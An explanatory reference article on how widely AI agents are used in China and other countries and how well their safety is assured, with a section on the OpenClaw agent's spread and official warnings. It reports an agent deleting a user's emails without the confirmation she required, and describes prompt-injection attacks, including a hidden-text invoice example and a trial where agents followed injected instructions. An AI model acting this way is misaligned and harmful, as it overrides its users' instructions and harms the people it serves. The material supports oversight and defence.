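# AI agent adoption and the maturity of safety practice in China and elsewhere

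## What counts as adoption of AI agents and what counts as assurance

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human involvement. Companies and individuals adopted agents quickly in 2025 and 2026 for work such as writing code, answering customers and doing office tasks. Over the same period, governments and developers began to write guidance for agents, test them and collect reports of their failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, argues that AI development and deployment have outpaced the institutions that should make sure AI works safely. Whether that is true of agents in China, the United States, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom depends partly on what counts as adoption and what counts as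 evidence of safety.

### An agent acts before anyone reads an answer

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent acts through tools, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes as software that allows an agent to execute actions and modify its environment. Tools can include an email account, a web browser, a customer database or a bank's payment system.

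A company might let an agent handle its shared inbox and supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, picks out the invoices, compares them with the orders in the accounting software, answers suppliers' questions and pays what is due. If a forged invoice arrives, a chatbot might wrongly tell the bookkeeper that it looks genuine, but the bookkeeper still has to make the payment and may notice the strange account number. The agent can make the same mistake and pay the invoice itself, and no one sees the payment until they read the bank statement.

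*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent general-purpose agents, makes the same distinction. Chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists kinds of damage that closely fit the invoice agent, including leaked private data, overwritten files, side effects in outside systems and unauthorised decisions.

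The severity of an error depends partly on whether someone can undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them if it makes a mistake, with one that emails outside parties. If the invoice agent files a message in the wrong folder, someone can move it back. A payment to a fraudster or a price the agent has promised to a supplier is much harder to reverse.

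IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but most descriptions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. China's official definition, which Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), is similar. The definition affects which systems count as agents. The invoice agent counts here because it chooses its own steps and can change things in other systems, while a mail filter that follows fixed rules does not, even if its vendor calls it an agent.

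### The model is only one part of the agent

The language model is the part of the invoice agent that interprets a message and decides what to do next. In IMDA's breakdown, an agent also has written instructions, a memory, tools, controls such as access limits and human approvals, and a log of its actions. The company chooses many of these. It can let the agent only read the accounts or also change them, and it can require approval for every payment, for payments above a set sum, or for none. Two companies using the same model could therefore run very different risks, but a test of the model alone would give both the same result.

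The outcome of an email incident in February 2026 depended on these other parts. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant through chat apps. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust, as The Daily Star reported in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox it deleted hundreds of messages, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

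In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggested that the real inbox may have been too large. The agent's working memory filled up, and the software compressed the contents to continue. A compressed record may leave out an instruction. Yue also said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed something. The cause is not settled, but both explanations concern the agent's memory and instructions, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

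Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it treats them as its user's. A fraudster might send the company a PDF invoice that tells the agent, in white type on a white background, to change the supplier's bank details and then delete the message. The bookkeeper wouldn't see the instructions, but the agent might follow them. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies in which testers put harmful instructions in the replies of a chatbot that the agent had to talk to. In some instances the agent followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. A model that resists such attacks more often would help the company, but so would accounting software that blocks the agent from changing bank details.

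Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by a test of one component. Staufer and colleagues apply the point to agents, whose safety depends on planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model. They warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents about the model alone may get "false assurance".

### Trying, using and scaling

Adoption means the use of agents by firms or people, and an adoption figure can count those that are trying, using or scaling agents. A company is trying an invoice-processing agent if it runs the agent on a copy of last year's mail, using it if the agent handles real invoices every week, and scaling it if it has extended the agent from a single office to all its subsidiaries.

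Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That share combines two-week trials with company-wide rollouts, and it does not show how many of the agents could make a payment. Staufer and colleagues add that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Counts of downloads or installations have a similar weakness, since people install software they never use.

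The distinction between trying agents and depending on them matters for safety because exposure rises with use. An agent that works on copies of a company's email and has no access to its bank account can waste staff time, but it can't spend the company's money. A high rate of people trying agents is therefore weak evidence that many depend on unchecked ones.

### Evaluation, audit and incident reporting

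Assurance is evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. It also notes that developers, firms that deploy a system and outside specialists can all carry it out. For agents, the evidence comes from evaluation, audit and incident reporting together.

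An evaluation is a test of what a system does, run by its developer or by someone else. To evaluate the invoice agent, testers would build a copy of the inbox and the accounting system, send in genuine, duplicate and forged invoices, some with hidden instructions, and count the wrong payments. That count would miss an agent that paid the correct sum after opening salary files it had no reason to read. IMDA advises testers to examine the steps as well as the result, checking whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs, and whether it asks for approval when company policy requires it.

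IMDA also recommends repeated tests, because the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs. Rare errors take many tests to find. If an agent makes a wrong payment in one of every thousand cases on average, and the cases are independent, it has a 99% chance of passing ten test cases. Testers would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

An audit is an independent check of a company's systems or practices against stated criteria. An auditor of the invoice agent would ask who can change its permissions, whether the approval rule for large payments works in practice, whether anyone reads the logs and whether the vendor's advertised test results are genuine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors must take on trust. They place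 the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the two highest not yet feasible. Their proposal is about the developers of the most capable models, not the firms that only use them, but they argue that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

Incident reporting means telling an authority, the affected party or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm. Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word for both events that caused harm and events that could have. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, that is an incident under both definitions. If the bookkeeper stops the payment,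 it is an incident for Wei and Heim and a hazard for the OECD. Either way, a report would be useful to other companies, which may have no one checking the agent's payments. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a common format with 29 criteria to make reports comparable across countries.

The weight of this evidence depends on who produced it and when. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer knows its own system best but has a reason to report good results, while outsiders are free of that conflict but often lack the access they need. Assurance firms have also told the UK government that they lack access, which the government attributes partly to clients' worries about commercial confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around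 them. For example, if the vendor replaces the model in the invoice agent, earlier test results apply to a different product.

### Five checks for comparing countries

The five checks below are this reference's own, not an official scale. Each tests whether a country has a particular kind of assurance for agents.

| Check | What it would mean for the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
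| 1. Guidance on agents | An authority advises the company to require approval for payments | Whether anyone follows the advice |
| 2. A test method specific to agents | Testers share a procedure for forged invoices and hidden instructions | Whether anyone has used it, and with what result |
| 3. Published results from an independent tester | Buyers can read how often the agent paid wrongly | How it performs after an update or with other permissions |
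| 4. A required audit | An outsider must inspect permissions, approvals and logs | What happens between audits, and whether the public sees the findings |
| 5. A duty to report failures | An authority learns that the agent paid a forged invoice | Failures that nobody notices or that the company conceals |

The checks are ordered from weakest to strongest evidence. Guidance shows what an authority wants. A test method makes measurement possible, but only published results show how a real product behaved. A developer that expects a poor result can decline a voluntary test but not a required audit. The reporting duty comes last because it adds evidence from actual use for as long as the product is in service, including failures that no tester or auditor foresaw.

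This order has weaknesses. A buyer may learn more from a thorough published test than from a compulsory audit whose findings stay confidential, and a reporting duty that nobody enforces yields little. Countries can also take the steps out of sequence, since a legislature can require reports before anyone has agreed on how to test. The checks also record only whether something exists, not how good it is. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

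### What "outpacing" can mean

People who say that adoption is outpacing assurance may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that adoption grows faster than assurance compares two rates, so it needs figures for both over the same period and the same group of firms. These could be the number of firms that used agents regularly in 2025 and in 2026, and the number of those firms whose agents had been independently tested. A single survey cannot supply these figures. Growth rates can also hide an increase in the number of firms with untested agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms using agents rise from 10,000 to 20,000 while those with an independently tested agent rise from 100 to 300. Testing has tripled and adoption has doubled, but the number of firms without an independently tested agent has risen from 9,900 to 19,700.

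A different claim is that assurance falls short of what present use needs, which could be true even if adoption stood still. Judging this claim requires a view of how much checking is enough, which depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Relevant evidence would be incidents that an ordinary test would have caught, or many agents that can make payments but have not been examined by any outsider. Although Brundage and colleagues use the word "outpaced", much of their case is of this kind. They compare AI with consumer products, company accounts and food supply, all of which receive more rigorous outside scrutiny. Someone who thinks the invoice agent needs no more scrutiny than a spreadsheet could accept all their facts and still reject their conclusion.

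Finally, assurance may exist without being public. The vendor may have tested the invoice agent thoroughly and published nothing, so its silence is not evidence either way. Staufer and colleagues allow for this by writing "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only where they could confirm an absence. Showing that private assurance exists would require the unpublished test reports, or confirmation from a regulator or auditor who had read them.

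## How widely agents are used in China, the United States and elsewhere

Shaqiu, a Chinese research organisation, found that 17.3% of Chinese enterprises used agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026).

### What the Chinese surveys count

Shaqiu's survey is reasonable evidence that more Chinese firms use agents than before, but poor evidence of how many depend on them. Xinhua's article doesn't state how many firms Shaqiu surveyed, how it chose them or what it counted as using an agent. A company where three employees let an agent sort their files could have answered yes, and so could a company whose agents run the warehouse. If Shaqiu asked mainly large companies, the result shows little about the small ones that make up most of any economy. If it surveyed a different mix of firms in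 2026 than in 2024, that difference could account for some of the increase.

Surveys with other questions have produced higher shares. In the third quarter of 2026, the consultancy KPMG found that 81% of the Chinese firms in its sample had deployed agents in their technology or IT functions, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). IT departments tend to adopt agents early, so the share of firms using them for ordinary business work is probably lower. The recruitment platform Zhaopin and Peking University's National School of Development asked about "digital employees" and found that 59.7% of enterprises used them to some degree, and that 13.4% had added them to the formal headcount with performance targets. Xinhua does not define a digital employee, and a scripted customer-service bot might count as one.

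China's official user counts are larger still, but they cover generative AI in general, not just agents. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Centre counted more than 700 million users in June 2026, up from 602 million at the end of 2025. About 76% used AI mainly to ask questions, which requires only a chatbot.

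Another official measure is the number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The Wire China cites China's National Data Administration, which put daily use at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion a few months later. It is hard to tell from this growth how many users were added, because an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens for a task as a chat does. If an agent uses ten times as many, moving fewer than one chat in twenty to an agent would raise the total by 40% with no new users.

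### Agents inside the apps people already have

The estimate of five to thirty times comes from *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), an article by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It argues that agents spread quickly in China mainly because Tencent and Alibaba own apps for messaging, payments and shopping. An agent is more useful when it can reach a person's accounts on such apps, and the two companies can connect an agent to their own apps without asking another company. Tencent lets people control its personal agent QClaw and its workplace agent WorkBuddy through WeChat, which many Chinese people already use for messages and payments. In the United States, someone who wants an agent to work across iMessage, Instagram and WhatsApp has to set up the access themselves.

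The large Chinese platforms released workplace agents in 2026, after the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular in China. Xinhua names Doubao Work, QwenWork and Kimi Work, which are named after chatbots from ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI. In May, Alibaba also released MuleRun, whose agents run code and automate tasks around the clock. These products let people without technical training build agents. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee with no programming background used WorkBuddy to make an agent that asks farm workers about a sick cow's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Mengniu told Xinhua that assessing a case at a farm now takes two hours, down from about a day and a half.

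The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has no comparable channel. This is more convincing for consumers than for offices, which already use American software. *微軟2026工作趨勢指數報告*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, reported that Microsoft counted fifteen times as many active agents in Microsoft 365 as a year earlier, and eighteen times as many at large companies. The article doesn't give a starting number, so it is unclear how many agents are now in use.

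Existing software seems to matter to agent adoption in Japan too. Mynavi News' *大企業の6割がAIエージェント導入に着手、責任の所在を明文化している企業は16％* (2026) describes a survey of 551 large organisations by Cybozu, a Japanese maker of office software. The most common kind of agent they had adopted or were considering, at 59%, was a feature of an online service they already used. A firm that gets its agents this way relies on the service's developer for much of the testing.

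### What the "AI plus" targets count

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set numerical targets for adoption under its "AI plus" initiative, which urges every sector of the economy to take up AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls, in translation, for the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and for their "adoption rate" to exceed 90% by 2030.

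The policy does not specify what these are percentages of, which could be people, households, companies or devices on sale. They also combine agents with smart terminals, and the policy's examples of those include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Someone who buys a new phone with AI features might count towards the goal without ever using an agent.

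News reports differ on what the adoption figures cover. According to The Wire China, the 70% refers to enterprises that have deployed agents in their workflows, in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) stays closer to the policy and describes a 70% adoption rate for smart terminals and agents, but an AI-generated digest beside the article changes this to adoption "in smart terminals". Xinhua describes the 2030 goal as covering "applications, including AI agents and next-generation smart terminals", which would also allow other AI products to count.

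Whether China meets its 70% target can depend on whether the measure is people with devices or companies with agents. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 750 of whom own an AI-powered phone, and 100 companies, 30 of which use agents. The town would be at 75% by the first measure and 30% by the second.

Shaqiu's 40.3% can be compared with the target only on The Wire China's reading of it. On that reading, the share of firms rose by 23 percentage points in about eighteen months and would need to rise by another 30 in the eighteen months to the end of 2027, which is a faster but plausible pace. On the other readings, Shaqiu's survey has no bearing on the target because it did not count phones or cars.

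### Surveys outside China

The consultancy McKinsey has measured two different stages of adoption. The 62% from its mid-2025 survey included firms that were only trying agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey ran the newer survey online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 nations. The 40% is based on the 36% of responses, roughly 620, that came from people at organisations of that size.

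Within companies, scaling is still uneven across business functions. Of all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

KPMG's global tech report for 2026, which surveyed 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries, has a much higher figure of 88%, but accounts differ on what it measures. *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, states that the executives' companies had already built agentic AI into their systems. Xinhua describes them as "incorporating" it, which would include projects still under way. The 88% is safest read as the share of firms that are trying or using agents.

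Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked about use more directly in its global workplace survey. In 2026, 30% of respondents said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% the year before, according to an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily (陈, 2026, *智能体深度入局 企业加速拥抱人机协同*).

The US Census Bureau's figure for businesses is lower than KPMG's 88%, even though it counts AI of any kind. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the survey question unchanged, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The share of US businesses using agents should therefore be no higher than 22%, provided that respondents recognise agents as AI. The two figures differ largely because KPMG surveys technology executives, whose companies are not typical of American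 businesses, most of which are small.

### Who asks and who answers

Two Japanese surveys from the summer of 2026 show how much the choice of respondents can change a result. Cybozu surveyed managers and IT staff at organisations with at least 1,000 employees from 6 to 9 July, excluding the information and communications industry. It found that 16% had introduced agents across the whole organisation, 30% had introduced them in certain departments or tasks, and 16% were running a proof of concept. The week before, the cloud-services company Serverworks surveyed 260 IT engineers. ITmedia's *ITエンジニアの8割超「AIは人間より優れた判断をする」と認める “でも任せられない”業務とは* reports that 28.5% of them said their employer had introduced agents across the company and 24.2% said it had done so in some departments. The share reporting company-wide use was almost twice as high among the engineers, a difference too large to be explained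 by the week between the surveys.

Most of these organisations also sell products or services related to their surveys. McKinsey, KPMG and BCG advise companies on adopting AI, Cybozu sells office software, and Serverworks sells cloud services. These interests don't make the figures false, but they give the companies a reason to survey people who are likely to be interested and to publicise results that help sales.

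CrewAI, which sells a platform for managing agents, surveyed 500 senior executives at companies with more than 5,000 employees, all of whom planned to expand their use of agents. Its press release, *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), also reports that 65% already used agents and that 81% had fully adopted them or were actively scaling them. A company that is scaling agents already uses them, so the two figures must refer to different groups or use different definitions of adoption. The release does not explain which.

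Commercial interests can also make survey results look worse. A consultancy that helps clients with disappointing projects benefits when a survey finds many such projects, and a company that sells controls for agents benefits when a survey finds few controls in place.

### Two figures of 40%

Shaqiu's 40.3% for China and McKinsey's 40% for large firms can't be compared directly because they count different firms at different stages of adoption. McKinsey's figure also isn't specific to the United States, since its respondents come from 97 countries.

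Both figures could be true of the same country on the same day. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms, of which 100 are large. Among the large firms, 80 use agents and 40 of those are scaling them, while 320 of the 900 small firms use agents. A survey of all firms would show 40% using agents (400 firms), and a survey of large firms would show 40% scaling them (40 firms). Another 40% figure refers to software rather than firms. 财联社's *企业级AI Agent进入深水区* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news agency, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise software applications would contain task-performing agents by the end of 2026.

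The table sets out the main figures by the stage they measure.

| Survey | Who answered | What the share counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG tech report, 2026 | 2,500 technology executives, 27 countries | Trying or using | 88% | 证券时报 |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Firms in China | Using, in technology or IT functions | 81% | Xinhua |
| Cybozu, July 2026 | 551 large organisations in Japan | Using, in whole or in part | 46% | Mynavi News |
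| Shaqiu, first half of 2026 | Chinese enterprises, number not stated | Using, not defined | 40.3% | Xinhua |
| BCG, 2026 | Respondents worldwide | Using, in workflows | 30% | 陈 |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | About 620 respondents at firms above $1 billion | Scaling | 40% | McKinsey; IDM for the sample |
| US Census Bureau, 2026 | US businesses | Using AI of any kind | 22% | Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis; Tabarrok |

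The rows cannot be used to rank countries. China's 81% and Japan's 46%, for example, are not comparable, because KPMG asked about IT departments and Cybozu excluded the information industry.

A fair ranking requires asking comparable firms the same question, and KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026 comes closest to this. In China, 81% of its sample had deployed agents in technology or IT functions, compared with 69% globally. Among firms of the kind KPMG surveys, those in China therefore appear to be ahead of the global average. This doesn't show that China leads the United States, since individual countries could still be above 81%. It also doesn't show that Chinese firms use agents more in sales or finance.

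Trends within one survey are more reliable than differences between surveys, because the wording and type of respondent usually stay the same between rounds. The share in BCG's survey more than doubled in a year, and McKinsey's rose by about half. Shaqiu's more than doubled in eighteen months. All three surveys point to rapid growth in agent use, though at different rates.

### How deep the use goes

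Most companies that have begun using agents do not yet use them at scale. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, about 15% said their companies made large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% said they were expanding their use, and 42% said they were testing a small number, according to Inc. Russia. The expansion was mostly in low-risk, repetitive work such as customer support and IT.

Agents are also less common the more independently they work. CNews' *Исследование «Инфосистемы Джет»* (2026) describes a survey of large Russian companies in which 59% had projects with semi-autonomous agents, which need a person's involvement, but only 15% ran them in everyday production. For fully autonomous agents, the shares were 25% and 8%. Similarly, about 27% of the engineers in Serverworks' survey would let an agent do technical research entirely by itself, but fewer than 9% would let it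 release software into live use.

Several Chinese sources describe agent use in China as shallow. In 艾瑞网's *2026年中国企业级 AI Agent 发展洞察报告* (2026), the research firm iResearch found that 83.7% of agents in Chinese companies gave only general assistance, while 16.3% did specialised work. These are shares of agents, not companies, and one specialised agent that controls a production line may matter more than a hundred that summarise meetings. Xu Qi, chairman of a supply-chain company, told 财联社 that many firms had only bought accounts for AI models and tried simple question-and-answer tools. Some of those firms may have said in surveys that they use agents.

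Other projects end at the pilot stage. 连线Insight's *逃离Agent坟场* (2026), a Chinese trade column whose title translates roughly as "Escaping the agent graveyard", describes agents that impress in demonstrations, perform worse with a company's real systems and fall out of use. The column presents a Baidu product as the remedy, and Xu's company has developed its own agent, so 连线Insight and Xu both have a reason to describe existing agents as inadequate.

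Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, gave Xinhua two reasons why agents have not moved further into core operations. The first is reliability over long tasks, because small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time, but a fifty-step task only about 60% of the time. A company might accept a 90% success rate for drafting replies to customers but not a 60% rate for closing its accounts. Zhong also cited security risks, including data leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control over what agents do.

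There is also evidence of deeper use. At its factory in Nanjing, the telecommunications company ZTE runs more than 80 agents, some of which decide which box of parts goes where on the production line and when. A wrong decision could stop the line. ZTE told Xinhua that the distance travelled each month to collect materials had fallen from over 400 km to about 160 km. The market-research firm IDC found that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun using generative AI in core processes such as research, customer service and marketing, though that figure covers all generative AI, not just agents, and only leading companies.

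*企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026) likewise describes agents as moving from helpful tools to the core of business. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, wrote the report with the security company 360. This description and ZTE's example are compatible with the surveys, because some large companies already depend on agents for important work, while many more use them for tasks where a mistake does little harm.

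Financial returns also suggest how deeply companies use agents, since a company that relied on them throughout its business would expect an effect on its results. Only 24% of organisations in KPMG's global tech report had achieved a return on investment across several uses of AI. In McKinsey's surveys, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 39% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, so the growth in scaling had not yet raised this share. PwC's *乘智而上，向新而行* (2026) found that 20% of the 1,217 companies it studied worldwide received 74% of the economic gains from AI. These figures cover all AI, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

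Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got far more positive results in its survey for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, in which 80% of organisations reported measurable returns. It surveyed more than 500 technical leaders with help from the research firm Material, according to its *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025). Both this figure and KPMG's 24% could be correct, because a single profitable project is enough for a measurable return, whereas KPMG's figure required returns from several. But Anthropic sells the models that agents run on, and its respondents may have been judging projects they had built themselves.

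### Controls at companies that already use agents

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned a survey of 685 chief information officers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026), 9% on average had more than 500 agents in operation, and only 10% said their organisation could reliably find and contain a faulty agent across its systems within one to two hours.

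Speed matters because an agent can keep acting until someone stops it. In the Emirates, 80% of the officers had seen an agent act against the company's intentions or policy while staying within its technical limits, and 62% said they had caught the problem before it did harm. Dataiku has an interest in reporting weak controls. The officers were also estimating their response to a hypothetical emergency, so a drill might have given a better or worse result.

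Cybozu asked about arrangements that a company either has or lacks, which makes the answers easier to trust. Of the Japanese organisations, 16% had documented who is responsible for an agent's decisions and actions, and 20% had a system for reviewing records of their agents' actions. Since 46% used agents, more than half of those users had no such review system, assuming all these percentages refer to the full sample.

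## OpenClaw in China: fast uptake and official warnings

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email, became a craze in China in early 2026. Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. By mid-March, hundreds of people had queued in Shenzhen for help installing it, and several national authorities had warned about its risks.

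### What OpenClaw does and what it can reach

People instruct OpenClaw through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack, and its tasks include drafting emails, coordinating schedules and answering customers' enquiries, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). Users in China can also connect it to WeChat or Feishu, an office messaging app.

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. Interesse's *China's Agentic AI Boom*, an article from a consultancy that advises foreign companies in China, explains that OpenClaw sends the user's request to an outside model, such as one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model breaks the request into steps. If the user wants the total of last month's receipts, the first step might be to open a folder. OpenClaw opens it and returns the contents to the model, which chooses the next step. This continues until the task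 is complete, even if the user has gone offline.

To work this way, OpenClaw needs broad access to a computer. It can read and change files, control the browser, use the network and, in many set-ups, run operating-system commands. Interesse points out that malware needs the same permissions. Owners can restrict the agent's access, but it can then do less, and setting the limits takes some skill. Ryan Xie, a teacher in the southern city of Jiangmen, told Bloomberg that he runs OpenClaw in an isolated part of his computer when he uses it to make slides and fill in forms. People who need help to install the software are unlikely to isolate it in this way.

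Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with some code, for a job such as updating a customer database. Anyone can write one, and sites such as ClawHub host thousands. A malicious skill is dangerous because the agent follows its instructions with whatever access the owner has already granted. The Wire China reported that the security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13% of the skills on two popular sites. That share includes careless code as well as deliberate attacks. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center found many counterfeit skills containing Trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as useful ones.

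### How it spread in China

Installing OpenClaw is hard for someone without technical training, and Chinese companies quickly made it easier. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD and Baidu, the five large cloud providers, all offered one-click hosting, which runs the agent on a rented server. According to Interesse, they did so because customers who host an agent with one provider tend to stay and also pay for storage, data traffic and model use.

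The companies also held installation events. Baidu gave free sessions to hundreds of people at its Beijing headquarters, and nearly 1,000 people gathered outside Tencent's Shenzhen offices one Friday in March. Freelancers on the online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu charged 50 to 700 yuan (about $7 to $100) to install and configure the agent. A Chinese university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warned that an untrustworthy installer could plant malware or steal the owner's access keys.

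Companies also adapted the software. Tencent built QClaw and a business product called ClawPro, which had 200 organisations in its first trial, while the start-ups MiniMax and Moonshot released MaxClaw and Kimi Claw. A guide from China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 2026) covers original copies of OpenClaw, customised versions and separately developed products with a similar design. CAICT wrote the guide with technology companies including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The variety of products makes it hard to decide who counts as an OpenClaw user. Someone who sends orders to QClaw through WeChat is running OpenClaw, perhaps without knowing it, but a customer of a similar product written from scratch is not.

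Interesse argues that price competition among Chinese model developers also helped uptake by making agents' heavy token use affordable for individuals and small businesses.

Local governments also offered money. Shenzhen's Longgang district announced grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for "one-person companies", whose founders use agents for work such as marketing and accounting. Wuxi, near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry. The Star's *China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, also lists Hefei among the cities offering large subsidies. These amounts are the maximum for a single grant, so they give little indication of how much the cities have spent or how many agents they have paid for.

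### Users and exposed installations

Nobody appears to have published a count of OpenClaw users by country. The closest substitute is the number of installations reachable from the public internet. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, a Chinese security analysis, cites the American security company SecurityScorecard's figure of more than 135,000 such installations worldwide in February 2026. The university notice gives more than 340,000 worldwide without naming the organisation that counted them. Interesse cites China's National Cybersecurity Alert Center for a figure of nearly 23,000 users with exposed systems, but does not specify whether all were in China.

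Researchers usually get such figures from scans, in which a program contacts a very large number of internet addresses and records which ones respond as OpenClaw would. According to the university notice, older versions accepted connections from any network by default, not only from the computer they ran on, so a scan could find installations whose owners did not know outsiders could reach them.

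A scan misses an agent on a laptop behind a home router, and it can count one person's three servers three times. It also locates the server rather than its owner, so an agent that someone in Chengdu runs on a rented machine in Singapore would count for Singapore. Above all, the result depends on how carefully people configure the software. If, hypothetically, one country had 100,000 installations with 5% exposed and another had 20,000 with half exposed, the scan would find 5,000 in the first and 10,000 in the second, and the country with fewer agents would appear to have twice as many.

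For the same reason, dividing 23,000 by 135,000 would not give China's share of OpenClaw users. The scans may have used different methods, so the difference between 135,000 and 340,000 does not prove that the number more than doubled.

The AIIA uses another measure, activity on OpenRouter, a service through which software can buy access to many models. By that measure, OpenClaw was the most active agent framework in the world. The figure reflects actual use, but it is global and excludes anyone who buys model access directly from a company such as Alibaba. The queues, the paid installers and the rush by cloud companies are good evidence that many people in China tried OpenClaw, but much weaker evidence of how many kept using it.

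### The official warnings

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the first official warning on 5 February, before the queues formed. In its vulnerability database, it reported "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

On 10 March, the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued a broader alert. According to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026), CNCERT warned that the default security settings were weak and that an attacker who got in could easily take full control. It also warned of prompt injection, malicious add-ons, known software flaws and agents that misunderstand their users. It said that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems (CGTN, 2026).

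MIIT's database followed on 11 March with a list of "six dos and six don'ts", which the Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted. The list advised offices to run OpenClaw on a separate part of their network, test it first, grant it as few permissions as possible and keep full records of its actions. It advised software developers to require human approval for important operations. Huanqiu also carried a warning to industrial companies that an agent with too much access could send wrong commands to machines, stop a production line or damage equipment.

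According to Bloomberg, the central government also warned state-run enterprises and government agencies on 11 March against installing OpenClaw on office computers, and the restrictions extended to banks. The Wire China later described the measure as a ban on the use of OpenClaw by employees of state firms and agencies. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, not a published order, so it is unclear how strict the rule was or whether employers could grant exceptions. Unlike the other March measures, which advised people on how to use OpenClaw, this one limited who could use it.

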